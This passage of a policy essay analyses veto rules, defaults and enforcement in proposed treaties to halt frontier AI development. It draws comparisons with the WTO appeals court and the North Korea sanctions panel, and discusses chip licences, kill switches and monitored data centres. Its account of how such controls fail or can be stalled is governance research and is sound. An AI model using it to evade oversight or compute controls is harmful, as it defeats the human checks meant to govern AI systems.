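Under Article XV, the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration". The accompanying paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including several years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. It leaves the details open and does not specify who would decide whether the conditions have been met. The decision would therefore fall to the council, where either country could refuse to lift the restrictions. The United States and Britain could each likewise refuse to lift the embargo on Iraq.

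A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It therefore couldn't legally restart its systems by leaving. The draft doesn't specify what would happen to a two-member council if one member left.

Some critics, who would prefer a slow and supervised build-up of AI, object that the draft has no exit plan and that restricting research may slow the safety work that would allow the halt to end. Defenders reply that the council could assess developers' safety evidence once there was some, and that nobody today knows enough to write better conditions. That reply is reasonable on what should count as safe, but it does not address a member that refuses to accept any evidence because it prefers the halt for other reasons. MIRI's main argument for leaving the end date open is that alignment may be very hard, so the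 agreement should allow for a long halt even if a short one proves to be enough.

Treaties normally lack an exit plan. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate what happens when a dissatisfied state wants to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any one member end it for everybody with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

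Finke proposes a different default for AI. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If we apply the three steps to this plan, we find that the halt ends if the parties agree on nothing, and that any one party can cause this if every party must consent. Finke allows for a variation in which a chosen subset of the parties could decide. He also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the five years preparing for its end.

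Conditions for ending a halt can also create vetoes. Finke points out that if the halt cannot end until a particular state joins a global AI project, that state gains considerable influence over how long the halt lasts. It could keep everyone else's systems off by staying out. MIRI's suggested conditions include a global project, so the final version should not make any one country's membership essential.

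### The earlier draft and a conditional treaty

MIRI's text developed from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the earlier draft, the council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and elected countries fill the other ten seats.

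| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary council decisions | Majority | Both countries |
| Starting a run between the two limits | 30 days without a reply counts as approval | Both inspectors must approve in writing |
| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | Majority | Both countries |
| Exempting a project from the limits | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body decides, either country can veto |
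| Challenge inspection | Majority | Both countries |

If all 15 members vote, eight can tighten the limits, but exempting a project takes ten, so no single country can block an exemption, but six together can. This makes it slightly easier to stop systems than to let them run. However, the same majority of eight could also approve a higher limit for everyone. If the head of the treaty's agency proposed one, supporters who were two votes short of exempting a project could allow it by loosening the rule for all projects.

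The default for starting a run also changed. Under the earlier text, a developer may begin if the agency does not reply within 30 days, so an overworked agency might approve runs by accident. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, so it can hold up a run alone, which no member state can do. Member states can appeal to the agency's director or to the council against excessive delays. Under the later text, a developer may not begin if the agency does not reply.

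On most rows the earlier draft looks better protected against a holdout. Its weakness is that the United States and China would together have only two of 15 votes, so the other members could impose limits on an industry that is mostly American and Chinese. MIRI says the two-country council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". It also argues that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent, which is true of any body in which each member has a veto. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a measure, a two-member body would block it 19 per cent of the time and a five-member body 41 per cent of the time. The two countries could admit new members without giving them vetoes, but the draft does not distinguish between members with and without vetoes.

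*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, instead proposes letting AI development continue until AI comes too close to escaping human control. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would then halt unsafe training. Government AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea. Developers of models above a certain size would submit to audits, and an international network of the institutes would have authority to pause development.

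Their recommendations contain no voting rule for that network. If the British institute considered a model too dangerous and the American institute did not, it is unclear who would prevail. With seven institutes and the error rates used above, a rule letting any one of them order a pause would miss almost no dangerous systems but stop 30 per cent of safe ones. If all seven had to agree to a pause, the network would miss 79 per cent of dangerous systems. A simple majority rule would miss 3.3 per cent of dangerous systems and stop about 0.02 per cent of safe ones.

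The default is also unclear. In one sentence, Scholefield and colleagues require the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops until they are satisfied. In the next, states must pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development continues until they object. An institute with too little evidence to reach either conclusion would not know which sentence to follow. The 2024 outline is closer to the stricter version for advanced general models, since laboratories would have to show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a level such as 0.002 per cent a year. Neither version explains how a paused project would get permission to resume.

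### Blocking the appointments

The most important veto may be in a clause that does not mention halting. For example, WTO rulings pass by reverse consensus, but appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, need ordinary consensus, so any member can block them.

The court has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. Judges serve four-year terms. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, and the court shrank as terms ran out. In December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear a new appeal, and the last term ended a year later. One government could close the court without winning a vote because the fixed terms worked, in effect, like an expiry clause.

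A losing government can now escape a ruling by appealing to the empty court, where the case stays pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case the EU had brought over Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same a month later with rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. Such appeals restore the veto that governments gave up in 1995, and any losing government can use them, not only the one that blocked the appointments.

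The United States argues that the court departed from the WTO agreements by creating new rights and obligations. In October 2026, the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejects the idea that the court should work fully while members discuss reform. Even if all 56 complaints are justified, the remedy goes far beyond them, because it disables appeals in disputes unrelated to those rulings. But a government with no practical way to correct a ruling may see little other leverage.

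On 24 November 2026, according to the WTO, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 of the 166 members, to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States again refused, which was enough to block the proposal under the consensus rule.

In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on a WTO rule that lets governments send a dispute to arbitration if both sides agree. Participants promise in advance to use arbitrators for appeals against each other. The arbitrators gave their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the EU over frozen fries. The arrangement seems to work for those who join, but it cannot bind anyone else. Brazil is a member and the United States is not, so it would not help Brazil enforce a ruling against American duties. In October 2026, WTO members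 also discussed making the first ruling final, which would solve the problem by removing the right to appeal.

MIRI's draft could fail in the same way, and faster. The Appellate Body took more than two years to run out of judges, but the CTB has only one Director-General, who serves a four-year term. If either country refused to agree on a successor, the post would be empty as soon as the term ended. Nobody could then issue an emergency limit, and the technical body could not propose changes to its rules, which it does through the Director-General. It might also be unable to order a pause. The two inspectors could still approve new runs, so a dispute over the appointment would weaken the powers to stop a run but not the power to start one.

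A simple remedy is to keep the current Director-General in office until both countries agree on a new one. That gives the country that likes the current one a reason to delay, but the post would stay filled. Another remedy is to let a deputy take over automatically.

The budget raises a similar question because the council adopts it by consensus and council members provide the contributions. Under Article III, if they cannot agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". This could mean that last year's budget continues or that the technical body has no money. Without money, a body that depends on inspectors, cameras and chip records would fail quite soon, even if the halt remained legally in force.

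### Sanctions without monitors

The UN's experience with North Korea shows what such a halt might look like. The Security Council imposed sanctions with no end date in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. In 2009 it set up a panel of experts to investigate violations, and its mandate had to be renewed each year. Russia could not lift the sanctions alone, because that would have taken a new resolution, but it could end the panel by vetoing a renewal.

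Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024. Thirteen of the 15 members voted to continue the panel, and China abstained. The panel stopped work at the end of April, while the sanctions stayed in force. Russia said the panel had lost its objectivity, and it wanted the sanctions themselves to need yearly renewal. Western governments pointed out that the panel had been investigating reports of North Korean weapons sales to Russia for the war in Ukraine. Russia may well have believed its criticism, but it also had an obvious interest in stopping the investigation.

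Later that year, 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed their own monitoring team, which published its first report in May 2025. The team has no UN mandate, and governments that distrust its members can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN panel.

The Security Council gave the rule and the monitoring different defaults. An AI agreement could repeat this by making a halt permanent while funding its inspectors one year at a time. If the funding lapsed, the United States and China might be able to check compliance for a while with satellites and spies, but countries without large intelligence services would no longer know whether anyone was obeying. They might then decide to ignore the halt themselves. To prevent this, the mandate and funding for monitoring should last at least as long as the halt.

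### When the operator has to act

All these defaults are legal ones, which determine what people are allowed to do. The physical default is what the machines do if nobody acts, and a running computer will normally keep running until somebody turns it off. If a halt body votes to stop a system and the operator ignores the vote, the system keeps running.

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours because the company obeyed it. A government that had decided to break an agreement would not obey such an order, and even an operator who meant to comply might be too slow. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take under three hours on 100,000 H100 chips, a little over a day on 10,000, and almost 12 days on 1,000. The draft's dispute procedure gives a country five days to answer a complaint, so a forbidden run on a large cluster could finish long before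 the answer arrived.

MIRI's draft deals with some of this by moving chips into monitored buildings. Every cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, and facilities that the CTB could not monitor properly would have to shut down. The physical and legal defaults are then the same, because equipment that nobody can check is off. But a government could expel the inspectors and switch the equipment back on. Other governments would notice, though they might not have time to do much.

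Scher and colleagues mention three stronger options that they left out of the draft, preferring what they call "minimal deterrence methods". One is to put key data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner broke the agreement. This resembles the EU's position with Russia's central bank assets, most of which are in Belgium. Another is to give the United States and China each a kill switch that could permanently shut down the other's large clusters. The third is a licence that expires.

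Under a licensing scheme, an AI chip would work only while it held a valid licence, perhaps for a month at a time. The chip would stop if nobody renewed the licence, whereas a kill switch works only if somebody decides to use it and the signal gets through. A new licence would restart the chip after a false alarm, while a permanent shutdown would make the loss lasting.

How quickly a licence could stop a system depends on how long the licence lasts. With monthly licences, a chip might run for up to a month after the halt body refused to renew its licence. That would be soon enough to end a long project on a small cluster, but not to interrupt a run that finishes in three hours. Shorter licences would be safer, but a brief failure in the renewal system could then shut down chips that hospitals and banks use for harmless purposes.

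Who grants the renewal matters more than the technology. If the host government grants it, the licence gives other countries no protection against that government. If the chip's manufacturer grants it, its home state could probably force it to refuse. Since Nvidia designs most AI chips, that state would usually be the United States, and China would have little reason to accept this without a similar power over American chips.

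The parties could also share the power. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key, although his own plan assumes that no such system exists. This would give every party a veto over everyone's computing. Suppose five parties must all renew every month, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing to do so because of a dispute, a technical fault or an attempt to extract a concession. The chance of at least one shutdown within a year would be 45 per cent. If any three of the five could renew, it would be about 0.01 per cent. The three would also have to be able to renew even if the country hosting the chips or its rivals objected, and neither side could be allowed to control the equipment that sends the renewals.

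No government could rely on such licences yet. MIRI cites an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions would take months. Manufacturers would then have to build the controls into new chips or add them to old ones. Chips without the controls would keep working after a licence expired. Until somebody had found and replaced those chips, an agreement would still need on-site inspectors and an operator willing to turn the machines off.
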